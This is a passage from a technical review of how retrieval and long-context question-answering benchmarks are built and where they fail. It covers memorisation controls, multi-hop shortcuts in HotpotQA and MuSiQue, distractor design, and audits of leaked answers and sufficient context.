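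Filtering also selects faulty questions. The accepted answer to "Who won last year's NCAA women's basketball?" is South Carolina, but the question doesn't say which year it means. A model has no good way to answer it, so the question will survive almost any filter of this kind. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is a cleaner test of memory. Each question asks for a single fact that doesn't change or has a stated date, makes the expected type of answer clear, and has an answer that Wikipedia supports. Many queries that people type into a search engine fail at least one of these conditions.

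String matching adds a less visible error. On the supported SQuAD questions, the official nanochat model scored 11.4% closed-book by exact match and 17.3% when a language model judged the answers, so exact match rejected about a third of its correct answers because of their wording. A model that answers "Wilhelm Röntgen" from memory fails the match, but given the passage, it can copy "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and pass. The filter would keep this question, and the experimenter would conclude that the model got the answer by reading, although it already knew the fact.

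Filtered question sets also go out of date. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) give the example of MuSiQue, which was built in 2021 so that models could not answer its questions without the text. Llama-3.3-70B has since reached an F1 of over 26% on it with no documents. Levy and colleagues measured 5% or less for their six models on questions from the same set. Differences in the prompt or the sample of questions probably explain part of the gap. Closed-book accuracy seems to depend on both the model and the prompt, so experimenters need to measure it in their own setup instead of quoting somebody else's figure.

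### Invented people and facts

A language model can't answer questions about an invented person from memory, so *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) introduces SynthWiki, a dataset about people who don't exist. GPT-3.5 invented names for fictional famous people, each with a random origin and occupation. GPT-4 then wrote a one-paragraph Wikipedia article about each person that had to answer two questions from a list of 20, such as "What is the name of {person}'s pet?" After cleaning, the dataset had 990 questions. One article describes Amalia Varela, an Argentine economist from Buenos Aires who supports the football team Racing Club.

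The distractors were biographies of other invented people, added in random order to fill the input to 1,000, 16,000 or 30,000 tokens (about 5, 95 or 180 biographies). All seven models became less accurate as the input grew. The two Claude models lost the least accuracy, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more, and most of the small open models collapsed. The open models again did worse when the right biography was in the middle. In longer inputs, the advantage of having it at the start shrank, leaving mainly the advantage of having it at the end. Memory therefore can't fully explain the curves that Liu and colleagues found.

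SynthWiki keeps models from recalling the answers but makes the search easy. Every question names its subject, and presumably only one biography contains that name, so a model can find the right passage by matching the name. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that real retrieval returns relevant distractors instead of random ones. A model can also guess some answers, such as Buenos Aires for the birthplace of an Argentine economist.

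A low score on invented facts is also hard to interpret. The model may be bad at reading, or the questions may just be hard. Gu, Bhat and colleagues therefore built two versions of the same collection of more than 6,000 documents. One is about real people and places. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences are otherwise identical. If $P_R$ is a model's score on the real version and $P_S$ its score on the invented one, the difference

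$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

is what the model gains from knowing the real world. They used 1,200 multi-hop questions and six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Without documents, the models' F1 was about 20 on the real questions and near zero on the invented ones. With ten documents, of which two to four were gold and the rest distractors, the gap closed, and sometimes the invented version came out ahead. Gu, Bhat and colleagues attribute this to the absence of interfering memories.

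*MemoReason* (September 2026) suggests the opposite. It replaces the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with invented ones. Rules keep the altered text consistent, so that the injured and the dead still add up to the number of casualties. Each of the 1,200 questions has ten invented variants, and the model gets one document with no distractors. When the text stated the answer outright and the replacements changed it, all nine models did worse on the invented version, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, and the drop was statistically significant for six. On questions that also needed arithmetic or inference, the drops were 6.5 to 8.1 points and significant for all nine. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a 78% increase in errors.

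The two results may be compatible. The real documents in *SynthWorlds* are new text about known facts, whereas a model has probably seen the Wikipedia introductions in *MemoReason* many times in nearly the same words. Familiar wording could make a passage easier to process even for a model that reads it properly. Consistent with this, only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers on the invented reasoning questions matched the real-world answer, so models rarely ignored the text and recited from memory. Familiarity helped them less directly, and *MemoReason* doesn't identify how.

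A single-gold score on famous subjects therefore probably overstates how well a model would read a company's internal documents, even if the model recited none of its answers from memory. Tests on invented facts avoid this problem, but a language model usually wrote their documents.

### Questions about recent events

Questions about events after a model's training ended also rule out recall, and the passages can be real articles. This works only until the next round of training. Gu, Bhat and colleagues note a similar problem with ToolQA, a 2023 benchmark that included arithmetic questions ChatGPT got wrong at the time. Newer models may have memorised many of the answers. Even on the day a test of recent events is released, it does not compare models with different training dates on equal terms.

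A fact that has changed also differs from a new fact. One of the original test questions asks which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for. The annotated answer is "currently a free agent", but the copy of Wikipedia that supplied the distractors lists him as a Baltimore Ravens player. A model may remember one answer and read the other in the documents. Many questions about current affairs create the same conflict, because the model has already learned last year's answer. These questions test how the model handles a conflict between memory and text, so a closed-book score near zero doesn't show that memory has no effect on its answers.

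### Replacing the answer in the gold document

Some experimenters create the conflict deliberately. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answer a question and replaced the answer throughout each passage with another of the same type. In their example, the question is whom the US fought in World War 1, and the altered passage says that the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model has used the passage if it answers "Taiwan" and its memory if it answers "Germany".

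They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. If $p_o$ is the share of altered items on which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute, the *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

The main reader was T5, a language model trained further on question answering. After training on Google queries, it rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on questions about news articles, it gave the original up to 75% of the time. Its other answers matched neither, and the ratio leaves them out, so a model could have a ratio of zero and still get most altered items wrong. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

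Human graders picked the substitute as the answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% for the original answer in unaltered ones. Part of the failure rate therefore comes from passages that the automatic replacement made clumsy.

The ratio is also hard to interpret for questions whose answers the model never knew. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can mean that the model trusts the passage or that it had no memory to fall back on. Restricting the test to questions that the model answers closed-book would fix this, but would favor well-known facts. Longpre and colleagues' restriction is weaker, because it only requires a correct answer with the original passage, which a model can give without having known the answer.

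Models trained on better evidence rely less on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a reader that takes many passages at once. When the retrieved passages reliably contained the answer, its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Google queries and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The ratio was higher when the passages contained the answer less often. Longpre and colleagues had trained their reader on one retrieved passage per question, which must often have lacked the answer. Such a reader learns to rely on memory because the passage is unreliable. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, reliance on memory fell to negligible levels, and F1 on a dataset from a different source improved by 4 to 7%.

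*MemoReason* runs a version of this test on newer models, varying the share of names and numbers replaced in a document. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. This held for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B, among others. A half-altered article about the Apollo programme contradicts what the model knows about Apollo, whereas a fully altered one describes a different programme and so doesn't conflict with that knowledge. Conflict with memory thus seems to lower accuracy beyond the effect of unfamiliar names.

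### Obedience and reading

A model that rejects a false passage may have read it perfectly well. Suppose the list of laureates says that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Marie Curie, and the model answers "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". It may have overlooked the passage, or it may have read it and concluded that it was wrong. To give the substitute, a model has to find the altered statement, with probability $d$, and then prefer it to its own knowledge, with probability $c$:

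$$p_s = d\,c.$$

A model that finds every statement but follows only half of them has the same $p_s$ as one that finds half and follows all of those. Only $d$, which is how often the model finds a statement, measures reading. The other factor is how often it follows a statement it has found.

How closely a model should follow the passages depends on its instructions. The prompt of Liu and colleagues restricts the model to the search results, so "Marie Curie" is the correct response to the altered passage. Yigit-Sert told the models to use the passages but to choose the most reliable information if they conflict. That study counted it as a failure when a model abandoned its memorized answer, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model kept it. The same behaviour would score well in one study and badly in the other, so their failure rates can't be combined to estimate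 how much models rely on their input in general.

Altered passages seem to have had some effect on T5 even when it kept its original answer. The reader trained on Google queries was less confident than with the unaltered passage in 62 to 76% of those cases, depending on the question set. A model that ignored the passage completely would have been equally confident both times. The lower confidence doesn't show that the model recognised an error.

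An experimenter can estimate the two factors separately by adding a version of the same passage about invented people. The model has no remembered answer to compete with this version, so $c$ should be close to 1 and accuracy is roughly $d$. If a model scored 90% on the invented version and gave the substitute answer to 60% of the real questions, its $c$ would be about 0.67, and most of its failures on the altered passages would come from rejecting the passage. The drops in *MemoReason* suggest that the invented version would understate $d$ by a few points, because unfamiliar names make reading slightly harder. A simpler check is to ask "According to the passage, who won?", so that the answer doesn't depend on whether the model accepts the passage as true.

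## Questions that need two or more documents

Invented names stop a model from answering from memory, but a model can still match a name in the question to one passage without reading closely. One possible remedy is to spread the evidence over several gold documents, so that matching a single passage is not enough. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of multi-hop questions, was a large early attempt to do this.

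### HotpotQA's two settings

Yang and colleagues started from the links in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. When one article links to another, the second article's subject can act as a *bridge entity*, which connects two facts but isn't named in the question. One of their examples is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to work out that this is Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. Crowdworkers saw two paragraphs at a time and wrote a question that needed both. Yang and colleagues planned a quarter of the questions as comparisons, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The dataset has 112,779 questions.

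In the distractor setting, each question comes with ten paragraphs. Eight of them are distractors, which a program picked because they share words and word pairs with the question. In the full-Wikipedia setting, the system searches only the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

To keep easy questions out of the test, Yang and colleagues moved 18,089 questions that mostly needed only one paragraph into the training data, and built the test sets from questions their own model could not answer with confidence. By their manual count, 92% of a sample from the validation set needed multi-hop reasoning. But as Jiang and Bansal point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019), the workers who wrote the questions never saw the eight distractor paragraphs. If those paragraphs are easy to rule out, a question written to need both gold paragraphs may be answerable from one.

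### Answering from one paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It reads the question with one paragraph at a time and produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. In the distractor setting, it reached an F1 of 67.08, while the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.76.

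To answer one HotpotQA question, a reader must give the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese reserve. The reader is supposed to go from the paragraph on the reserve, which mentions bonobos, to the paragraph on the bonobo, formerly the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can copy the former name from it without knowing anything about the reserve.

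The bonobo question still meets the formal definition of a multi-hop question in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022), because neither paragraph alone establishes the answer. However, a model only has to pick the right words to score, and here it can do that by elimination.

People can also answer many bridge questions without one of the gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the gold paragraph that held the answer and the eight distractors, but not the other gold paragraph. The students' F1 was 82.06, against 87.37 for a group that saw all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues also classified 100 bridge questions by hand, and only 27 needed both gold paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo case. In 26, part of the question was redundant, such as a description of the founder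 of a company that had only one founder. Eight were simple one-fact questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The model's F1 fell only to 52.13 when Min and colleagues cut each question to five tokens, starting from the question word. Shortcuts worked less well on comparison questions. On those that need both facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the model scored 54.46, near chance.

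In the full-Wikipedia setting the model's F1 was only 38.40, 28 points lower than in the distractor setting. (The paper's text gives 38.06, but in its table that is another system's score.) Much of the drop comes from the search, which has trouble finding a paragraph about bonobos from a question that doesn't contain the word, so the lower score doesn't prove that a larger collection forces a model to combine facts. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.12, and adding the two gold paragraphs raised this to 53.12, so about half of the drop was a retrieval failure.

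### Distractors that block the shortcut

Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One of these questions is about the title that IFFHS, a football statistics body, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and no distractor mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote about anyone else, so a reader can answer without finding out who the father is.

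Their repair was a program that copies the gold paragraph containing the answer and changes the answer to something similar, such as "World's Best Defender". In the copy, it replaces the paragraph's title, and any mention of the other gold paragraph's title, with titles of unrelated articles. The copy matches the end of the question as well as the original does but is about someone else, so choosing between them requires identifying the father. The program also adds a real article with the borrowed title, so that an unfamiliar title doesn't give the fake away, and removes an old distractor for each paragraph it adds. In 50 examples checked by hand, no fake contradicted the right answer.

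Min and colleagues used real paragraphs instead. They took the eight of 50 search results per question that their model rated most likely to contain an answer. In a second version, they first kept only paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs.

| Model | Score | Original distractors | Harder distractors | Harder distractors, after training on such distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
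| Min and colleagues, one paragraph at a time | F1 | 67.1 | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| The same, distractors of matching type | F1 | 67.1 | 40.7 | 58.4 |
| Jiang and Bansal, standard model | Exact match | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Jiang and Bansal, two-step model | Exact match | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |

The drops are good evidence that the models had relied on shortcuts. In 96.3% of the standard model's new errors, its answer included text from a fake paragraph. The recovery after training is harder to interpret, because Min and colleagues' model regained about two-thirds of what it had lost while still reading one paragraph at a time. It can't have learned to combine facts, so it must have found some other way to recognise the gold paragraph. Jiang and Bansal's models may have done the same.

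Some questions can't be made to need a second paragraph by adding distractors. An example is the question of who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director. A single paragraph states both that *The Babadook* was that film and who produced it, so a distractor could make a second paragraph necessary only by contradicting this one.

### Making the last step depend on the first

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses two probabilities to describe when a model does better on a multi-hop question by skipping steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a $k$-step question right with probability $p$, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. If it goes through every step, it succeeds with probability at most $p^k$. If it skips to the last step, its chance of success is $r$, which doesn't shrink as the question gets longer. With $p = 0.9$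 and $k = 4$, $p^k$ is 0.66, so a model with $r = 0.7$ does better if it ignores the first three steps. A good multi-hop question therefore needs $r < p^k$.

MuSiQue builds its questions from single-fact questions in five existing datasets. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). MuSiQue tests each pair by removing the linking name from the second question and giving the rest to trained models, along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. It rejects the question if the models can still answer, and only 26.5% of second questions passed. It also rejects first questions that models can answer with no paragraph at all. Crowdworkers then wrote the final wording. MuSiQue has 24,814 questions, and its distractors are gold paragraphs from other questions.

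Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA from templates and Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. If Wikidata lists B as A's father and C as B's father, a rule produces a question asking who A's paternal grandfather is. The program checks that the paragraph on A mentions B but not C. The distractors cover the same types of entity as the gold paragraphs, which should prevent the bonobo shortcut.

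A model that reads one paragraph at a time averaged an F1 of 86.7 on the generated questions. Ho and colleagues put the 80% of questions it solved into the training data and drew the test set from the remainder. A single-paragraph model scored 55.9 on the resulting dataset, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA.

Trivedi and colleagues compared all three datasets by giving models incomplete inputs. These are F1 scores for the answers, with 20,000 training questions from each dataset:

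| Input | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and one selected paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question, no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People, with the full input | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that was never given the question got half the available score. The template questions and their paragraphs are probably regular enough that a trained model can guess what the question will be about. Yes-or-no answers, which make up 31% of the dataset, also make guessing easier. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that the necessary facts tend to be in the first sentence of a paragraph in both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and that this bias is stronger in 2WikiMultihopQA.

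MuSiQue did much better on these checks. But the filters used models from around 2020, and newer models may find shortcuts that those models missed.

### Taking away one gold document

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested this on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They removed one piece of gold evidence at a time and counted how often a model that had been right became wrong. Let $I^+$ be the questions that a model answers correctly with the full input, $H_i$ the pieces of gold evidence for question $i$, and $D_{ih}$ equal to 1 if the model is still right without piece $h$, and 0 otherwise. The *behavioral necessity rate* is

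$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i\in I^+}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h\in H_i}(1-D_{ih}).$$

If every piece were necessary and the model never guessed right, the rate would be 100%. As a control, they removed the same amount of background text. The averages over the three models, in per cent, are:

| Dataset | Necessity rate | Full input | Background removed | One gold piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
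| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA with complete false chains added | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Even on MuSiQue, a current model still got nearly three quarters of the questions it had answered correctly right without a supposedly necessary paragraph. The model may already know the answer, find it through another passage that nobody labelled, or use a surface cue. These figures don't show how often each happens, but memory probably accounts for a good part, because the questions are about real people and places in Wikipedia.

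Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, separated out part of the effect of a model's memory. They asked Qwen2.5-7B the first step of each MuSiQue question separately, excluded the questions where it knew that fact, and removed the first gold document from the rest. The removal lowered the score of a version trained on MuSiQue from 63.9% to 36.2% on two-step questions, but on four-step questions the score went from 56.2% to 57.2%. This fits the argument of Trivedi and colleagues that the shortcut remains useful as the chain gets longer. The test does not fully rule out memory, because the model could have known the final answer without knowing the first fact.

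Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented entity names and complete competing paths to other answers. In their illustration, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript held in Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote one held in West Museum. Asked where the son's manuscript is, a reader that only looks for a museum will find two. The necessity rate rose to between 93.9% and 95.0%, while accuracy with the full input was still 68.5% to 83.5%. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers exactly matched the end of one of the added competing paths.

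Part of the rise occurs because a competing path is still complete after Tao and colleagues delete a piece of gold evidence, so a model that would otherwise have guessed now has a convincing wrong answer to choose. The rate therefore measures both how well the test penalizes guessing and how much the model uses each fact. Both are desirable for a test designer.

### Order and distance

When a question has several gold documents, their order can matter as well as their position. Huang and colleagues arranged the gold documents of 2,417 MuSiQue questions in the order of the reasoning steps, in reverse, and as in the original data. For eight Qwen and Llama models without extra training, order made little consistent difference. After training on MuSiQue, all eight did best with the documents in reasoning order, 1.0 to 3.7 points above the original order, and worst in reverse, 1.4 to 4.3 points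 below it. The training data was not arranged in reasoning order. A model that processes text from left to right can use the first fact when it reaches the second document, but can't use the second fact while processing the first document. Training on multi-hop questions may teach it to use the earlier fact in this way.

Huang and colleagues also put the last gold document at the end of the input and inserted zero to five distractors between the gold documents. Models without extra training did worse as the gold documents got farther apart. But the added distractors also moved the earlier gold documents away from the end of the input, a favoured position for many models, so the drop could be due to their position rather than the distance between them.

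Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, argue that the positions of the gold documents, the ones needed to answer a question, matter more than the distance between them. They divided 18 documents into beginning, middle and end sections of six each, and tested questions that needed two gold documents. Spreading the two further apart within one section usually changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. Moving both to another section changed it by 8.3 points on average on MuSiQue, and by up to 14.75. The design doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because changing the distance means moving at least one document. In the end section, for example, a greater distance also brought the second document closer to the end. A full answer would require testing all 153 possible pairs of positions.

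When the gold documents were in different sections, accuracy was closer to that of the worse section. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle and 21.5% with one in each. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Weakest Link Effect". Some of it follows from simple arithmetic. If a model finds each document independently, with a probability that depends only on its section, the split accuracy should be the geometric mean of the other two:

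$$A_{\text{split}} = \sqrt{A_{\text{beginning}}\,A_{\text{middle}}} = \sqrt{29.7 \times 18.7} \approx 23.6.$$

Qwen2.5-14B's measured accuracy was 30.1%, about 2 points below the 31.7% the formula gives, so the effect is real but modest. Zhang and colleagues' description of a "collapse" to the weaker section is too strong for Qwen, which scored 28.2% with both documents in the middle.

Zhang and colleagues also told the models which two documents held the answer. On MuSiQue this raised accuracy in the end section by 4.8 to 11.5 points, so a good share of the failures there came from not finding the documents. The gain is an upper limit on that share, since the hint also reduces 18 candidates to two. Without any hint, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning was as accurate as when it was given only the gold documents. The order of retrieved documents matters for ordinary models even in short inputs.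 *Attention Basin* (2025) reordered five retrieved documents to put the best ones where each model's attention is strongest, and accuracy on multi-hop questions was equal to or better than with simpler orderings.

### Tests that need more documents

Newer tests use longer inputs and whole collections, but each question often still needs only a few documents. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), 72.6% of the questions need evidence from several pages, but only 165 (10.9%) need several PDFs. The cross-document questions in *SciDocBench* (2026) cover two to four scientific papers, whereas a real literature review may cover dozens. Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions with prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The spread in accuracy between 16 models was 59.2 points on these questions, compared with 13.9 on the source questions in the same multiple-choice format, so the new version distinguishes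 models much better.

Questions that need more documents are not reliably harder. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports accuracy of 61.2% on 186 questions that combine pages from one document and 75.7% on 186 that combine pages from different documents. Boundaries between documents may help a model organise its search, or the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

### What single-gold tests can borrow

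MuSiQue itself supplies the best evidence that distractors, more than the number of gold documents, decide what a model has to read. Trivedi and colleagues kept the questions and the gold paragraphs and changed only the distractors, which came either from all of Wikipedia or from the gold paragraphs of other questions. F1 for the answers was:

| Paragraphs | Source of distractors | Model that reads one paragraph | Model that reads all |
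|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All of Wikipedia | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| 10 | Other gold paragraphs | 28.0 | 54.1 |
| 20 | All of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| 20 | Other gold paragraphs | 32.0 | 42.3 |

Doubling the number of paragraphs barely affected the single-paragraph model when the distractors came from Wikipedia, but changing the source of the distractors lowered its score by 10 to 15 points. With 20 paragraphs and Wikipedia distractors, a model that never saw the question identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, but its F1 fell to zero with distractors from the other source. The gold paragraphs evidently looked different from ordinary Wikipedia text. The original single-gold data may have the same weakness.

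The experiment with shortened questions also works on a test with a single gold document. An experimenter can cut the Nobel question down to "who got" and leave the five extracts in place. If the reader model still finds the answer much more often than chance, the distractors contain too few people who could be the answer.

In a test with only one gold document, the counterpart of a competing path is a distractor that meets all but one of the question's conditions. If the question asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the distractor could be a passage saying that Jacobus van 't Hoff received the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry, or that Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared the physics prize in 1902. The model then has to use both "first" and "physics" to get to Röntgen.

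## Audits of whether only one document holds the answer

A near-miss distractor, such as a passage on the first chemistry prize, is useful only if it does not contain the answer. The original data relies only on a string filter to ensure this. The filter can miss a passage that contains an answer when the question has several good answers, when the passage words the answer differently, or when the passage dates from another month.

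### Leaks in the original recipe

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 NaturalQuestions-Open queries. The workers found more than one for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. One query was about when the film of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. The original annotators looked only at pages chosen for them, and two of them agreed on an answer just 49% of the time. If the accepted answer is the cinema date, the filter keeps a chunk that mentions only the premiere, and a model that takes its answer from that chunk gets no credit.

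In a sample of 100 questions, 13 had an answer that depended on the date. The question about Robert Griffin III's team has this problem because his status changed between the time the question was annotated and the date of the Wikipedia copy that supplied the distractors. The filter keeps passages that call him a Baltimore Ravens player, so a model that answers "Baltimore Ravens" scores zero even though it followed its instructions.

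Liu and colleagues knew about both problems. They reran the experiment on questions that Min and colleagues' annotations marked as unambiguous and got similar results. This is good evidence that ambiguity did not produce the U-shaped curve. The rerun doesn't address paraphrases, because a distractor can still state a question's only answer in words the filter doesn't recognise.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, looked for passages wrongly labelled as not answering the question in data for training retrievers. Each question in this data comes with gold passages and "hard negatives", which are much like hard distractors. GPT-4o mini flagged hard negatives that seemed to answer the question, and GPT-4o checked them. GPT-4o confirmed at least one in 19,199 of 58,568 Natural Questions items (33%) and 4,756 of 84,516 HotpotQA items (6%).

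The Natural Questions share is high partly because those items have about 98 hard negatives each. If every distractor answers the question with probability $f$, independently of the others, an input of $k$ passages contains at least one leak with probability

$$1-(1-f)^{k-1}.$$

If a third of the items with 98 hard negatives have at least one that also contains the answer, then the fraction of hard negatives that do so, $f$, is about 0.4%, and 7% of 20-passage inputs would have such a leak. But the prompt held at most 25 passages per question. If GPT-4o mini never saw the rest, $f$ is about 1.6%, and 26% of 20-passage inputs would have a leak.

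GPT-4o's labels are also rough. On 670 question-passage pairs, its agreement with human assessors was 0.39 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is about food, it accepted a passage on a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. In another case, the flagged "negative" was right and the gold passage was wrong. For a question about when the premier ice hockey league was established, the flagged passage gives 1917, while the gold passage gives 1997, the year a single team was founded.

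Two smaller audits found fewer leaks. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had Claude read 100 pairs of a distractor and a question, some from HotpotQA, and Claude found no distractor that answered its question. But half of the pairs used a random question, and finding none in the other 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text and images, people checked documents that a retriever had ranked highly and found that 2.5% to 3.3% were relevant despite their labels. Its annotators had been told to look for similar questions and label documents for all of them. By the formula, even a 1% rate per passage puts a leak in 17% of 20-passage inputs.

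### Sufficient context

A gold label describes one passage. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a label for the whole input. For a question $Q$ and an input text $C$, the context is *sufficient* if and only if

$$\exists A' \text{ such that } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C.$$

A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The definition of sufficiency doesn't mention the accepted answer, so it also works for questions that nobody has answered yet, and a text with a false answer can be sufficient. For example, a text that says Marie Curie won the first Nobel Prize in physics would be sufficient for the question of who won it.

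Joren and colleagues add further rules. A reader may combine facts but may not supply missing links, so a text that says where Bob's mother was born doesn't establish where Bob was born. If several answers are plausible, the text must also make clear which one fits. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory text is insufficient, so an input about Robert Griffin III can be insufficient even if it includes the gold document, when another passage says he is with the Ravens and neither gives a date.

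To apply the definition at scale, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a rater. On 115 inputs labelled by people, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for a check for the accepted answer string. The string check identified only 76% of the sufficient inputs, and 13% of the inputs it accepted were insufficient. The string filter relies on the same check, so it probably misses many passages, although these 115 inputs were chosen to be difficult.

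The rater then labelled 55.4% of 500 MuSiQue items insufficient, which is surprising because MuSiQue supplies every supporting paragraph by design. Correcting for the rater's error rates on the 115 inputs raises the figure only to 57%, but those inputs contained no MuSiQue questions, and the rater may do worse on chains of up to four steps. The labels still predict accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83.4% of the sufficient MuSiQue items correctly and 49.5% of the insufficient ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 74.0% and 40.4%.

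Across datasets, the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of the inputs that the rater called insufficient. Joren and colleagues sorted these cases into eight types:

- The question has a yes-or-no answer.
- The question offers few options, such as which of two bands has more members.
- The question is ambiguous and the model guesses the intended reading.
- The text has a fragment of a multi-hop chain and the model infers the rest.
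- The text has part of the chain and the model knows the missing fact.
- The chain has so many steps that the rater misses it.
- The model knows the answer without any text.
- The rater or the grader made a mistake.

They believe that closed-book knowledge explains most of these answers. But when they removed the questions each model could answer closed-book, the models still gave many correct answers on insufficient inputs, so memory of the final answer can't be the whole explanation. Results on the 115 human-labelled inputs suggest that rater error is another cause. On the insufficient ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each right 9.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.1%, and all three declined to answer at least half the time. Those questions were harder to guess, which explains some of the difference from the 35–62% figure, but many of the inputs behind that figure probably did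 contain the answer.

### When a missing gold document doesn't mean a missing answer

Some benchmarks count a refusal as correct and an answer as wrong whenever the retrieved passages include no document labeled gold. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this rule on RECOR, a set of conversations in which each new question depends on the earlier ones. For 858 questions in 11 domains, they took the top five documents from each of four retrievers and had the language model phi-4 judge from the content whether the documents supported the reference answer.

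The rule works worse as retrieval gets better. In the table, nDCG@10 measures, from 0 to 1, how close the gold documents are to the top of the first ten results. A false miss is an input that contains the answer but no gold document. Precision is the share of inputs without a gold document that lack the answer, excluding those the judge called partly sufficient.

| | BM25, latest question only | BM25, whole conversation | Three BM25 searches with expanded queries | The same plus vector search |
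|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | .18 | .44 | .55 | .59 |
| Inputs with no gold document | 72% | 35% | 23% | 18% |
| False misses among them | 28% | 45% | 68% | 72% |
| Precision, judged by phi-4 | .68 | .44 | .18 | .10 |
| Precision, judged by Qwen3-14B | .84 | .69 | .29 | .21 |
| Precision, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 on a sample | .70 | .62 | .23 | .21 |

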